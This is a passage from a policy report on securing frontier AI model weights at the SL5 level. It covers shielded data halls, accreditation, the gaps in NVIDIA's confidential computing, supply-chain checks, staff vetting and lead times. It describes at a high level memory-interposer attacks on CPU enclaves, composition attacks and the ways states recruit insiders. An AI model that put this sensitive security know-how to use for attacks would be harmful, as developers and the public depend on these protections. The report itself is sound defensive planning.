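Costs are even less certain. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, but that covers whole data centres. The estimate does not show how much more a shielded hall would cost than an ordinary one, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to shield its next hall. A sensible compromise may be to pay early for whatever is hardest to change, such as land, a stronger roof, space for filters and separate utility routes, and leave the vestibules and shielded racks until later. The developer would then have to finish the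 shield before filling the hall with machines, or shut the hall down to finish it afterwards.

### How much shielding is enough

Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strict the emission rules should be. They ask which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should belong to. These zones take account of the distance and the building between the equipment and a possible eavesdropper. They also ask whether shielded racks need to meet the full NSA specification or only a weaker version.

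How much shielding a data center needs depends partly on where the encryption keys are, since stray signals are more likely to reveal a key than a full set of weights. If a company could keep its keys inside a few well-shielded devices, it might need less shielding for the rest of the hall. But the chips also handle keys, because they have to decrypt the weights before using them. Better chips could therefore reduce the need for shielding, but a company building now doesn't know what those chips will be able to do.

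Private companies also lack some of the information they would need to decide on shielding. For a SCIF, a certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans using threat information from the NSA. The government classifies the threat lists, as well as the weaknesses and countermeasures of a particular site. Without access to these, a company would have to guess what a foreign state can pick up, and could pay for unnecessary shielding or leave a gap without knowing it.

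It is also unclear how far Red Zones must separate their power, cooling and fire suppression. Two zones that share a water loop have a metal path between them, and an attacker could stop both by shutting down the shared pumps. Separate systems avoid this but need more equipment and space. Engineers settle these systems early in a design, so a company that wants to keep its options open has to plan for the stricter requirement.

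NIST has not yet filled the gap. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling controls to a related initiative.

### Who certifies the building

For a SCIF, the site security manager inspects the work and collects the documents, and a separate accrediting official approves the design and accredits the finished facility. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, if a SCIF loses its accreditation, the government records the loss in a central repository.

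In the SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager takes the accrediting official's place. A company could therefore let the person who supervised the construction also approve it. That person would know the building well, but would be under pressure to open a very expensive hall on time. Thiergart and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

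Government accreditation may not be available to a company that only wants to protect its own models. A US military SCIF, for example, needs an official sponsor and proof that no existing SCIF would meet the need. Nevo's proposal avoids this problem because the government would own the facilities and run them through public-private partnerships. A private company could instead hire an independent firm to measure the emissions and inspect the building, and give that firm the right to refuse approval. The firm could check that the shield meets its specification, but without the classified threat information it could not judge whether the specification is strict enough.

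## Chips and supply chains: security features that take years to design

A shielded building gives little protection against an attacker who controls a server inside it or tampered with the server before it arrived. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also set requirements for accelerators, the chips that train and run the model. Most of the required features are part of the chip's design, so an AI developer cannot add them itself.

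### Where a running model exposes its weights

An AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs), known as the host, and usually several accelerators. The host loads the weights from storage and sends the accelerators their instructions. Encrypting the disks doesn't protect the weights once they leave storage, and an attacker could then look for them in four places:

- host memory, which the weights pass through on their way to the accelerators
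- the links that connect accelerators to the host and to each other
- the accelerator's own memory, which holds the weights for as long as the model runs
- the accelerator's computing cores, which can only work with unencrypted numbers

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine between users) has full access to host and GPU memory, according to ACM Queue. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor can read the weights without touching the hardware. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the work in a protected environment that even the machine's administrator can't read.

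### What the SL5 standard asks of an accelerator

Each accelerator needs a root of trust, a small part of the chip that every other protection relies on. The manufacturer gives it a secret identity key, for example by burning microscopic fuses. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware (its built-in software) and rejects any other firmware, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Firmware runs all the other protections, so an attacker who could replace it could switch them off.

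The accelerator must also support attestation, which means that it records which firmware it started with and signs the record, so that another system can check the chip before sending it anything sensitive. Accelerators that work together check each other the same way, without relying on the host.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control which parts of its memory the host can read, with no way for the host to override it. The accelerator must also encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators and run only signed programs. Tamper protection must cover the cores and memory as well as the root of trust, and may include erasing secrets when someone tries to open the chip. The standard lets each organisation choose its tamper protection, so a developer would have to work out the details before putting them in a contract.

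### Following one block of weights

Suppose an SL5 developer is training a model, and one block of its weights is on an encrypted disk. A separate server holds the key. With the accelerator that the standard describes, the block could travel as follows:

1. The key server asks the accelerator for an attestation report, checks it, and sends the key in a form that only this accelerator can open.
2. The host copies the encrypted block into the accelerator's memory.
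3. The accelerator blocks the host's access to that memory and then decrypts the block.
4. The cores use the weights and calculate changes to them, exchanging encrypted data with other accelerators.
5. The accelerator encrypts the updated block and then restores the host's access.
6. The host copies the encrypted block back to the disk.

In steps 3 and 5, the accelerator must shut the host out before it decrypts the block. Otherwise, a compromised host could copy the decrypted weights before losing access.

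On NVIDIA's current chips, the block instead goes first to a confidential virtual machine, a protected area on the CPU that the rest of the host cannot read. Software there decrypts the block, re-encrypts it with a key it shares with the GPU, and leaves it in a staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the block from the buffer and decrypts it. The host's administrator sees only encrypted data, but the CPU handles the unencrypted weights, so the developer has to trust the CPU too.

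### What chips on sale in 2026 can do

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines the H100 from outside, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tests Blackwell's B300. Together with the SL5 standard, these papers show fairly clearly what is missing.

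| SL5 requirement | What Blackwell offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and signed firmware | An identity key in the chip, and firmware that NVIDIA has signed | Outsiders can inspect little of the design |
| Attestation | A signed report from each GPU | No proof of how the switches between GPUs route data |
| Isolation controlled by the accelerator | Blocks the host from protected GPU memory | Relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine |
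| Encrypted links | Encryption to the host and between GPUs in a server | Traffic between servers needs further protection |
| Authorised code only | Signed firmware, with other checks relying on the CPU | No defence against harmful combinations of approved operations |
| Tamper protection | Little against someone who opens the chip package | Cores and memory where data is readable |

The encrypted links between GPUs are an improvement on Hopper. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that when several H100s work together, their direct connections are unprotected. In one Hopper mode, NVIDIA removed encryption from these links to improve performance.

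Relying on the CPU is a bigger problem because researchers keep finding ways to break CPU protections. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets into the confidential virtual machine also effectively defeats the GPU's protection.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. When current CPUs encrypt this memory, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. In TEE.fail, the attacker works out secrets by observing these results, while in Battering RAM, the attacker makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Installing such a device is much harder in a guarded data centre, but a dishonest technician or supplier might still manage it.

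NVIDIA's threat model includes some physical attacks, so Thiergart and colleagues go a little too far in saying that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's model covers attackers who have physical access to the host, tap its connection to the GPU or even remove the GPU. It excludes opening the chip package to probe the memory and wiring inside. Such an attack is difficult and could easily destroy the chip. The chip would also have to stay powered, because its memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off. But an OC5 attacker could afford to practise on many identical chips first.

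Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does. Yin and Wang, citing the H100 study, say the GPU only blocks access to the memory. They also found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed in confidential mode. This fits their account but doesn't prove it, since a fast encryption circuit might also cause little delay. The difference matters most if someone opens the GPU package, so an SL5 developer would need a definite answer from NVIDIA.

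NVIDIA's next chip generation, Vera Rubin, is in production, according to Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says one rack forms a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. This should make it easier to protect a model too large for one server. But the protected domain includes the CPUs, so the developer probably still has to trust them, which is the main thing the SL5 standard is meant to change.

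### How much confidential computing slows a model down

The performance loss from confidential computing depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 server with confidential mode on and off. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on the B300.

| Work | Chip | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
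|---|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, with tuned software | B200 | About 1.5 per cent |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs, with tuned software | B200 | About 3 per cent |
| Running a model on one GPU, with unmodified software | B200 | 35 to 39 per cent |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10 to 13 per cent |
| Running a 27-billion-parameter model, with default settings | B300 | 13 per cent |
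| Running models made of several "experts", with default settings | B300 | 25 to 28 per cent |

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations themselves. Most of the delay comes from communication, because each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a language model with about 181 separate commands, and confidential mode increased its time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the commands into one, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

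Changing the software can recover much of the lost speed. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of the loss for the 27-billion-parameter model by changing one setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, which is plausible for well-tuned software but not for every workload.

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it. With a 10 to 13 per cent slowdown, a 90-day training run would take roughly 10 to 13 days longer. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server. Frontier training also sends data between thousands of servers, so the slowdown could be larger there.

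These results need some caution because Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang work at Phala Network, and both companies appear to have a commercial interest in the technology. Most of the B300 figures also come from single runs. All the figures are for the protection on sale today, so a chip with everything in the SL5 standard could be slower. Confidential mode also switches off some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, which would make debugging inside a weight enclave even harder.

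### Why a missing feature takes years to get

Designers can add circuits to a chip only until tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to give chipmakers their requirements during the architecture and design phases and write them into the purchase contract. They say hardware security features take years to develop, but do not say how long each stage takes.

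| Stage | What a customer can still influence |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Which security features the chip will have |
| Detailed design | How a planned feature works; a major new one would probably delay the chip |
| After tapeout | Firmware, if the chip already has the circuits it needs |
| Delivery | Whether to accept the chips, after testing a sample |
| After installation | Settings, software and the manufacturer's firmware updates |

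Confidential GPUs give a rough idea of how long security features take to develop. Researchers proposed a design called Graviton in 2018 but could test it only by emulation, because they couldn't change a commercial GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur date early access to NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to July 2023 and general access to February 2024. The five years between the Graviton proposal and early access don't measure NVIDIA's development time, because nobody outside the company knows when it started.

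Customers may also have to wait for a feature that is already in the chip. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) updated its release notes with the firmware version needed to enable a confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs. The following month, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that no cloud provider yet offered Blackwell's B100 in that mode.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building AI governance functions into chips, focuses on options that companies could deploy relatively quickly, with 2027 as the target.

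Starting early matters because a new chip feature could miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Suppose architecture and design take 24 months, and then producing and testing the first chips, mass production, and installation take 6 months each. These durations are unsourced assumptions. A developer that asked for a new feature in October 2026 would have it working in April 2030. If the chipmaker already had a design with the feature ready for tapeout, the developer would have it working in April 2028.

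Once a chip's design is finished, spending more money can't shorten the wait for new hardware security features by much. A developer can pay for faster delivery of existing chips, but it can't add circuits to them. A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does, doesn't have to persuade a supplier to include a feature, but it must still include the feature before the design is finished.

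Flaws in existing hardware can take just as long to fix. *TEE Anchor* says that removing the main cause of TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires changing the CPU's encryption circuits. An older version of Intel's technology for consumer processors resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed with every write. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that chipmakers later gave up resistance to physical attacks to protect terabytes of memory with very little slowdown. Chipmakers therefore know at least one solution, but data centres would have to wait for new processors to use it.

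### Two interim routes

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two interim approaches meant to stop composition attacks, which combine approved operations in harmful ways that code signing alone does not prevent. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory to another location, and another might send that location's contents to the host as an answer. Each is harmless alone, but together they could send out the weights.

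The first approach follows a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the developer does not have to trust the host CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory. Its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order, so the check would fail if the host inserted an extra copying step. *Ascend-CC* (2024) reports minimal slowdown when running large language models on Huawei's Ascend 910A, with no changes to the AI software.

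Ascend-CC shows that an accelerator can protect itself from its host, but developers cannot order it as a product. NVIDIA's GPUs accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so a customer could not add the same checks alone. The Huawei chip also has its own general-purpose processor cores, including one that runs the firmware and boots separately from the host. A chip without suitable parts might need new circuits, and the developer would again have to wait for the next design.

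The second approach doesn't need the chipmaker's help. Programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels, and engineers can fuse many small ones into a larger one. The developer would allow only a few fused kernels, after checking that none could leak the weights, alone or in combination. One kernel might take in a user's text and return the next word, and the host couldn't interrupt it or choose which memory it reads.

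Like a data centre with fixed software, this would suit a finished model better than one still in development. Researchers would need kernels for training and for studying the model's internal workings, and Thiergart and colleagues list whether this is feasible as an open question. Judging by Asad and Grunseid's experiment, bundling work could reduce the slowdown, but it wouldn't make the program secure.

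Fused kernels also still depend on the CPU. The accelerator must run only approved kernels, and on Blackwell the check that ensures this relies on the CPU's protected environment. A developer would still have to guard against attacks such as TEE.fail, mainly by controlling physical access to the servers.

### Checking where the hardware came from

Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection, including these features. Their supply-chain rules mostly follow existing NIST guidance.

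The developer keeps a list of its suppliers, ranks them by how critical their parts are, and continually assesses their security. It uses contracts to extend the same requirements to subcontractors, and it examines its suppliers' suppliers. To keep out counterfeits, it buys from approved manufacturers and sellers. It also checks critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

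The US government could help here. Its Trusted Foundry programme vets chip suppliers, but private companies can use it only when working on a government contract. IFP proposes that the government map the AI supply chain from manufacturing to deployment, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with the goods. It also wants the government to share more anti-tamper technology with chipmakers, which officials have sometimes refused to do because the technology is sensitive.

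Under the standard, developers also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is a good way to find a design fault, because every chip of that model will have it, but it is much less useful against an attacker who has altered only a few chips.

Suppose a delivery of 10,000 accelerators includes 10 that a spy has altered. If the developer inspects 100 at random, it has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of picking any of the altered chips. It would need to inspect about 2,600 for a 95 per cent chance, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Some of the most revealing inspection methods, such as removing a chip's layers one by one to photograph its circuits, destroy the chip.

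Attestation can prove that a chip has the right identity key and firmware, but it doesn't show what else is in the server. A device between the memory and its slot would not appear in the GPU's attestation report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* therefore recommends assessing a protected processor's surroundings separately.

### Hardware with an unknown history

A developer that decides on SL5 late will probably want to use accelerators it already owns or rents. These chips may have passed through several warehouses, cloud companies and repair shops with no record of who handled them. The developer can reinstall the firmware and check its signature, replace the disks and look for extra components, but it can't retroactively monitor how the chips were made and delivered.

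The inspectors also need a reference to compare the hardware with. A server contains thousands of parts, and manufacturers may change some of them between batches without telling customers. An unfamiliar chip could be a spy's device or a cheaper voltage regulator. To detect an alteration inside a chip, the developer might need the manufacturer's design files and a laboratory.

An SL3 developer might reasonably accept this risk after a thorough check. At SL5, where the attacker may have had access for decades, it is safer to keep such hardware outside the weight enclaves and use it for less sensitive work. The developer can request better records for new orders even before deciding to activate SL5. Sealed deliveries and a record of each handover cost little compared with the chips, but the developer has to arrange them before the goods leave the factory.

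### Several suppliers, or the newest chip

The standard recommends using several suppliers where possible, so that one company's failure doesn't stop the work. For accelerators, this helps availability more than secrecy. A second type of accelerator that holds the weights gives an attacker another way in, unlike a second encryptor on the same link. The developer also has to adapt and check its software for both types.

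Few accelerators support confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's Hopper as the only one that offered it on a large scale in 2025. *EnclaveX* (2026) also lists chips from the British company Graphcore, but a frontier developer could not easily move its training to them.

Developers want the newest chips because these chips can train larger models faster. New chips may also be more secure, as Blackwell's encrypted links show. But independent researchers have had less time to look for flaws in them, and NVIDIA discloses too little for outsiders to judge the design from documentation alone. Gu and colleagues published their study of the H100 two years after NVIDIA opened early access to the chip's confidential mode. A developer that waited that long for every new chip would fall behind its competitors.

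IFP suggests the government could keep a reserve of critical AI components for emergencies. The reserve would supply hardware with a known history at short notice, but the chips would become outdated in storage. A reserve for running an existing model could use older chips, since the model would already fit them. A reserve for training the next frontier model would need new chips regularly, and each new batch would have to go through the same checks.

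## People: vetting, two-person rules and clearance times

Some people at an SL5 site must be able to change its protections. They sign the programs that may run in a weight enclave, hold the encryption keys, replace broken accelerators and carry drives between buildings. An accelerator that accepts only signed code gives no protection if the person who signs the code works for a foreign state.

### How an attacker recruits someone

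The simplest method is a bribe. Paying an engineer $10 million would use 1 per cent of an OC5 operation's maximum budget. The attacker would look for someone with access and a reason to accept, such as debts or a grievance against the company. They might first ask for something harmless, since an employee who has already taken money finds it harder to refuse the next request or report it.

Extortion also works on honest people. An attacker might threaten to reveal a secret or to harm relatives it can reach. A background check can reveal that an employee has family abroad, but not how that person will react to a threat. IFP wants AI companies' staff to have a clear way to report threats to government agencies. It adds that anyone who could single-handedly undermine a nationally important system may eventually need special protection.

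A state can also recruit an engineer before the company hires them. The candidate has a real degree and work experience, does the job well, and moves after a year or two into a role with access to the weights. According to RAND's 2024 scores, this is likely feasible for attackers at OC4 and above. A search of criminal and financial records will probably find nothing, because the state would choose someone with a clean record.

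### The five sensitivity levels

Under the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, every position in the company has a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical systems. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever someone's duties change. The standard describes only the lowest and highest levels and leaves the exact definitions to a separate framework document.

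| Level | Screening | Monitoring | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary company access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Closer than at SenL-2 | Also to report foreign contacts and limit second jobs |
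| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Closer than at SenL-3 | Also to follow two-person rules and report travel |
| SenL-5: custodians of the weights | Interviews as for SenL-4, with screening repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also to follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

In the March 2026 text, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's long questionnaire for security clearances. The company checks the answers against sources a private employer may legally use. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the web version of this control, drops the form and says the task force is still working out how to vet staff at the highest levels.

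The 13-month screening interval for SenL-5 is surprisingly long, since RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Monitoring between screenings may make up for some of the difference. It combines information from security, legal and personnel staff, and the company can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear.

### Where two people must act together

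Two-person approval of code changes begins at SL3. At SL5, two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights and their encryption keys, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a key between two people, so that neither can use it alone.

SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

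This escort rule could be very demanding, because offices with terminals on the SL5 network are also Red Zones. If 100 researchers without SenL-5 worked in such an office and one custodian could watch five of them, the company would need 20 full-time custodians just to watch them. It could instead raise the researchers to SenL-5, but the level would then cover far more people than the custodians it is meant for. The web version of the screening control refers only to unescorted access to weight enclaves, a narrower requirement that would be easier to manage.

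Two-person rules also require a lot of staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks. Keeping two on duty takes more than eight people, and probably ten once the company allows for holidays and illness.

Two-person rules work only if an attacker would find it much harder to recruit two people than one. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that neglecting personnel security would jeopardise multi-person control of the master signing key for the internet's domain name system. If each custodian independently had a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for the same attacker, the chance that any given pair both did would be 0.01 per cent.

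| Custodians | Chance that at least one works for the attacker | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 26 per cent |

If better vetting halved the chance that each custodian could be recruited, the chance that at least two of 100 could be recruited would fall from 26 to 9 per cent. The two would still have to work the same shift, and rotating the pairs makes that harder to arrange. But a state that recruits one custodian can ask that person to suggest a second, which would make the real risk higher than calculated here.

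### What a government clearance adds

A security clearance is a decision that someone is eligible to see classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. Government employees and contractors can hold one. An AI company cannot get clearances for its staff on its own, because a government agency has to sponsor each applicant. RAND notes that the applicant's duties must also require access to classified information. Protecting a private company's model does not by itself meet that condition.

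Government investigators can use records that a private employer cannot see. For example, they can compare an applicant's foreign contacts with what intelligence agencies know about another country's spies. A company might learn that a candidate once worked for a small foreign consultancy, but only an intelligence agency may know that the consultancy is a front. The SL5 Task Force says its private system would benefit greatly if the government shared information.

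The government also keeps checking people after it clears them. Its continuous vetting system automatically searches records and alerts security staff to problems, including some that nobody had reported. This is more useful against bribery than a single check at hiring, because debts and grievances can develop later. But neither kind of vetting can reliably identify someone no agency yet suspects.

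### How long a clearance takes

A contractor's employee currently waits about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126, which is more than half the wait. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for staff with clearances, reports these figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations.

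Some official figures are shorter, but they measure different things. The government-wide figures here come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Its high-risk cases include Top Secret clearances, and its moderate-risk cases include Secret clearances.

| Measure | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk | Cases included |
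|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, whole process, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | All |
| Government-wide, whole process, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days | Fastest 90 per cent |
| Government-wide, investigation only, April to June 2026 | 82 days | 57 days | All |
| Government target for the whole process | 75 days | 40 days | Not applicable |

The contractor figures are the best guide for an AI company. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that government-wide averages include a great many military recruits, whose own averages are quite different. Older figures also need caution, because GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that 86 per cent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 per cent. Agencies say they have corrected their method for data from the 2025 fiscal year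 onwards.

Waiting times may fall further. A DCSA official said at a conference that AI could cut parts of the process from "months to hours" (Defense One, 2026). But the number of pending investigations rose again in 2026, partly because continuous vetting produces alerts that investigators have to follow up.

About 80 per cent of government workers can start after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though this figure comes from incomplete data. An AI company could also let new staff start early, and Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access with extra safeguards. It would be safest to keep these staff away from the weights until their vetting is complete, because quick checks are the easiest for a planted candidate to pass.

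### Legal limits on private vetting

A company that vets its own staff must follow employment and privacy laws written for ordinary jobs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in California and Illinois, and name three laws that could restrict it.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must describe the investigation in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report. These requirements are reasonable for a credit check, but they could reveal to a suspected spy what the company knows. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that they can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

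The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees rights over the personal data their employer holds, including the right to ask what it has collected. A company that records what its custodians do on restricted systems would need to decide in advance what it may keep and what it must disclose. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans. An SL5 site in Illinois that used fingerprint readers at its doors would need consent forms and rules for deleting the data.

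The company might avoid some of ICRAA's requirements by doing the investigations in-house, but it would then have to hire the investigators. Just Security suggests two other solutions. The government could keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about each person's access, or Congress could override the state rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the private companies that run nuclear power plants to screen workers before they can enter protected areas unescorted. The screening includes a psychological assessment and a fingerprint-based FBI criminal-record check. IFP cites the commission as a precedent for changing employment law so that AI companies can screen people with sensitive access. The comparison is useful because the employers are private and most workers never handle classified information.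 But jobs at a power plant are fairly fixed, while AI researchers often change projects and may need new access each time.

### Researchers who are not US citizens

US security clearances are generally available only to citizens, which excludes many people who build frontier models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The share without citizenship is lower, because some have since become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. AI companies do not publish figures.

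Export law can restrict foreign employees' access even if they pass every check. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

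A similar order could stop work at an SL5 site if too many custodians were foreign nationals. If five of a company's ten custodians were foreign, it would lose all five at once, and the remaining five could not fill two posts around the clock. The company therefore needs spare custodians as well as good vetting.

Just Security opposes a general ban on foreign staff and recommends vetting people by their contacts and conduct. Most employees would need only simple checks, people who test unreleased models would be asked about their foreign ties, and the few who can move the weights would face the most rigorous vetting. Companies would still need export licences for some staff, especially Chinese citizens. They must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

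Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. Checking a school, former employer or referee may be difficult in a country whose government is the likely attacker.

### Private or government vetting

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued in her May 2025 talk *Security* that US clearance processes are "too slow to be workable" for AI companies. She said that many technical staff are not citizens and that companies may be unable to replace some of them. She also thought that the strict compartments typical of US secret programmes, which let people see only what their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much. If a training run fails, an engineer may need to check the data, code and hardware logs together, but in a strict system each might require a separate permission.

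Thiergart instead proposes adapting what the government already does and adding new methods where necessary. Her argument about speed has weakened a little since she spoke, because the government-wide time for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases fell from 201 days that quarter to 148 in early 2026. But the 243-day average for contractors is still longer than the task force's six-month target for activating SL5.

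The case for government vetting is that a private check may be fast but miss the people who matter most at SL5. Thiergart's own task force now describes a formal government partnership as the path with the "strongest assurance", though such a partnership might need new legal authority. A June 2026 national security memorandum could help, since it directs defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies and lists help with vetting as one possible form of support.

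A company could also seek clearances through classified government work. It would first need a suitable contract, and would then have to pass checks on its own security and foreign ownership. DCSA aims to complete these checks within 14 days in 90 per cent of cases, but that target is little guide to how long they take now.

Private vetting can start immediately, while government vetting gives better information but depends on officials, laws and contracts that the company doesn't control. It would be sensible to vet everyone privately now and seek government checks for the few people who can sign code or move weights. Many of the other researchers could then keep working without clearances. A custodian who is not a citizen would still be a problem, unless the government agreed to vet that person in another way.

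### The lead time of a vetted workforce

A company that postpones vetting until it needs SL5 will probably miss the six-month target, even if it avoids government clearances. It first has to hire investigators and lawyers, write the rules and decide who hears appeals. Then it has to screen its current staff. Some will fail or refuse the monitoring, and the company will have to screen their replacements too.

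Suppose 300 employees need thorough vetting, each case takes 40 hours, and ten investigators each spend 30 hours a week on cases. The vetting would take 40 weeks.

| Step | Time | How the company could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the vetting office | 6 months | Hire experienced investigators |
| Screen 300 current employees | 9 months | Use 20 investigators and finish in about 4.5 months |
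| Recruit and screen replacements | 6 months | Start as soon as each vacancy appears |
| Train guards and operators | 3 months | Train people while their screening is under way |

These steps take two years if done one after another, or about 16 and a half months with 20 investigators and training done alongside the screening. Replacements would still be delayed with government clearances, because if an agency rejects someone after eight months, the next candidate may have to wait another eight.

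Training takes time because guards and operators have to learn a different way of working. Guards must rehearse reaching an alarm within minutes. Operators must learn to repair machines in pairs, without the usual remote access, and to refuse shortcuts even when an expensive cluster is idle. They can practise in a mock facility before the real one opens.

Vetting current staff early is easier than converting a finished building, because research can continue while investigators work. But vetting goes out of date. If the company repeats all 300 checks every 13 months and each repeat takes as long as the original, it needs about seven permanent investigators, even if it never activates SL5.

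## Which controls can wait and which must start years ahead

Vetting goes out of date and chips lose value in storage, so a developer has good reasons not to pay for every SL5 control at once. It can postpone a control only if it can still finish the work before a model needs the protection. Lead time, the time from deciding on a control to having it working, ranges from an afternoon to several years.

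### Sorting the controls

Late-bindable controls can wait until shortly before a developer needs them. Design-dependent controls work only if the building, chip or network was designed for them. A developer also has to plan a vetted workforce well ahead, because it takes so long to assemble.

The last column of the table shows what a developer loses if it changes its mind later.

| Kind of control | Example | Level | Lead time | Cost of reversal |
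|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and policies | Shorter access list | SL3 | Days (estimate) | Almost none |
| Settings and policies | 24-hour wait before code changes | SL4 | Days (estimate) | Almost none |
| Settings and policies | Ban on phones near the weights | SL4 | Weeks (estimate) | Lockers and guards' contracts |
| Software and procedures | Permitted interfaces and research tools that work with them | SL3 | 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Engineers' time |
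| Software and procedures | Testing and signing all code for a weight enclave | SL5 | 6 to 12 months (estimate) | Engineers' time |
| Ordered equipment | Data diodes and a separate network for logs | SL4 | 1 to 3 quarters (estimate) | Loss on resale |
| Ordered equipment | Encryptors from two manufacturers | SL5 | 1 to 3 quarters (estimate) | Loss on resale |
| Vetted staff | Top Secret clearance for one contractor | SL5, if the government takes part | 243 days (published) | A replacement has to start again |
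| Vetted staff | Private vetting of 300 people | SL5 | 16 to 24 months (estimate) | Salaries, and staff who leave |
| Buildings | Accreditation of a secure room | SL5 | 12 to 18 months (published) | Fees and redesign |
| Buildings | New shielded hall | SL5 | 24 months (estimate) | The price of the shield, or a long shutdown to add it later |
| Chips | New security feature in an accelerator | SL5 | "Years" (published); 42 months (estimate) | Waiting for the next chip design |

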